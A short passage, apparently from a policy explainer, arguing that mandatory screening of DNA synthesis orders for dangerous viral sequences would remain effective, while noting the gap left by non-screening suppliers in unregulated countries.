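Controls on physical materials would still work after that. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and many already do voluntarily. Governments could require all of them to check, without slowing any military programme. An armed group could still get around the checks if it found one supplier that doesn't do them, in a country that doesn't require them.
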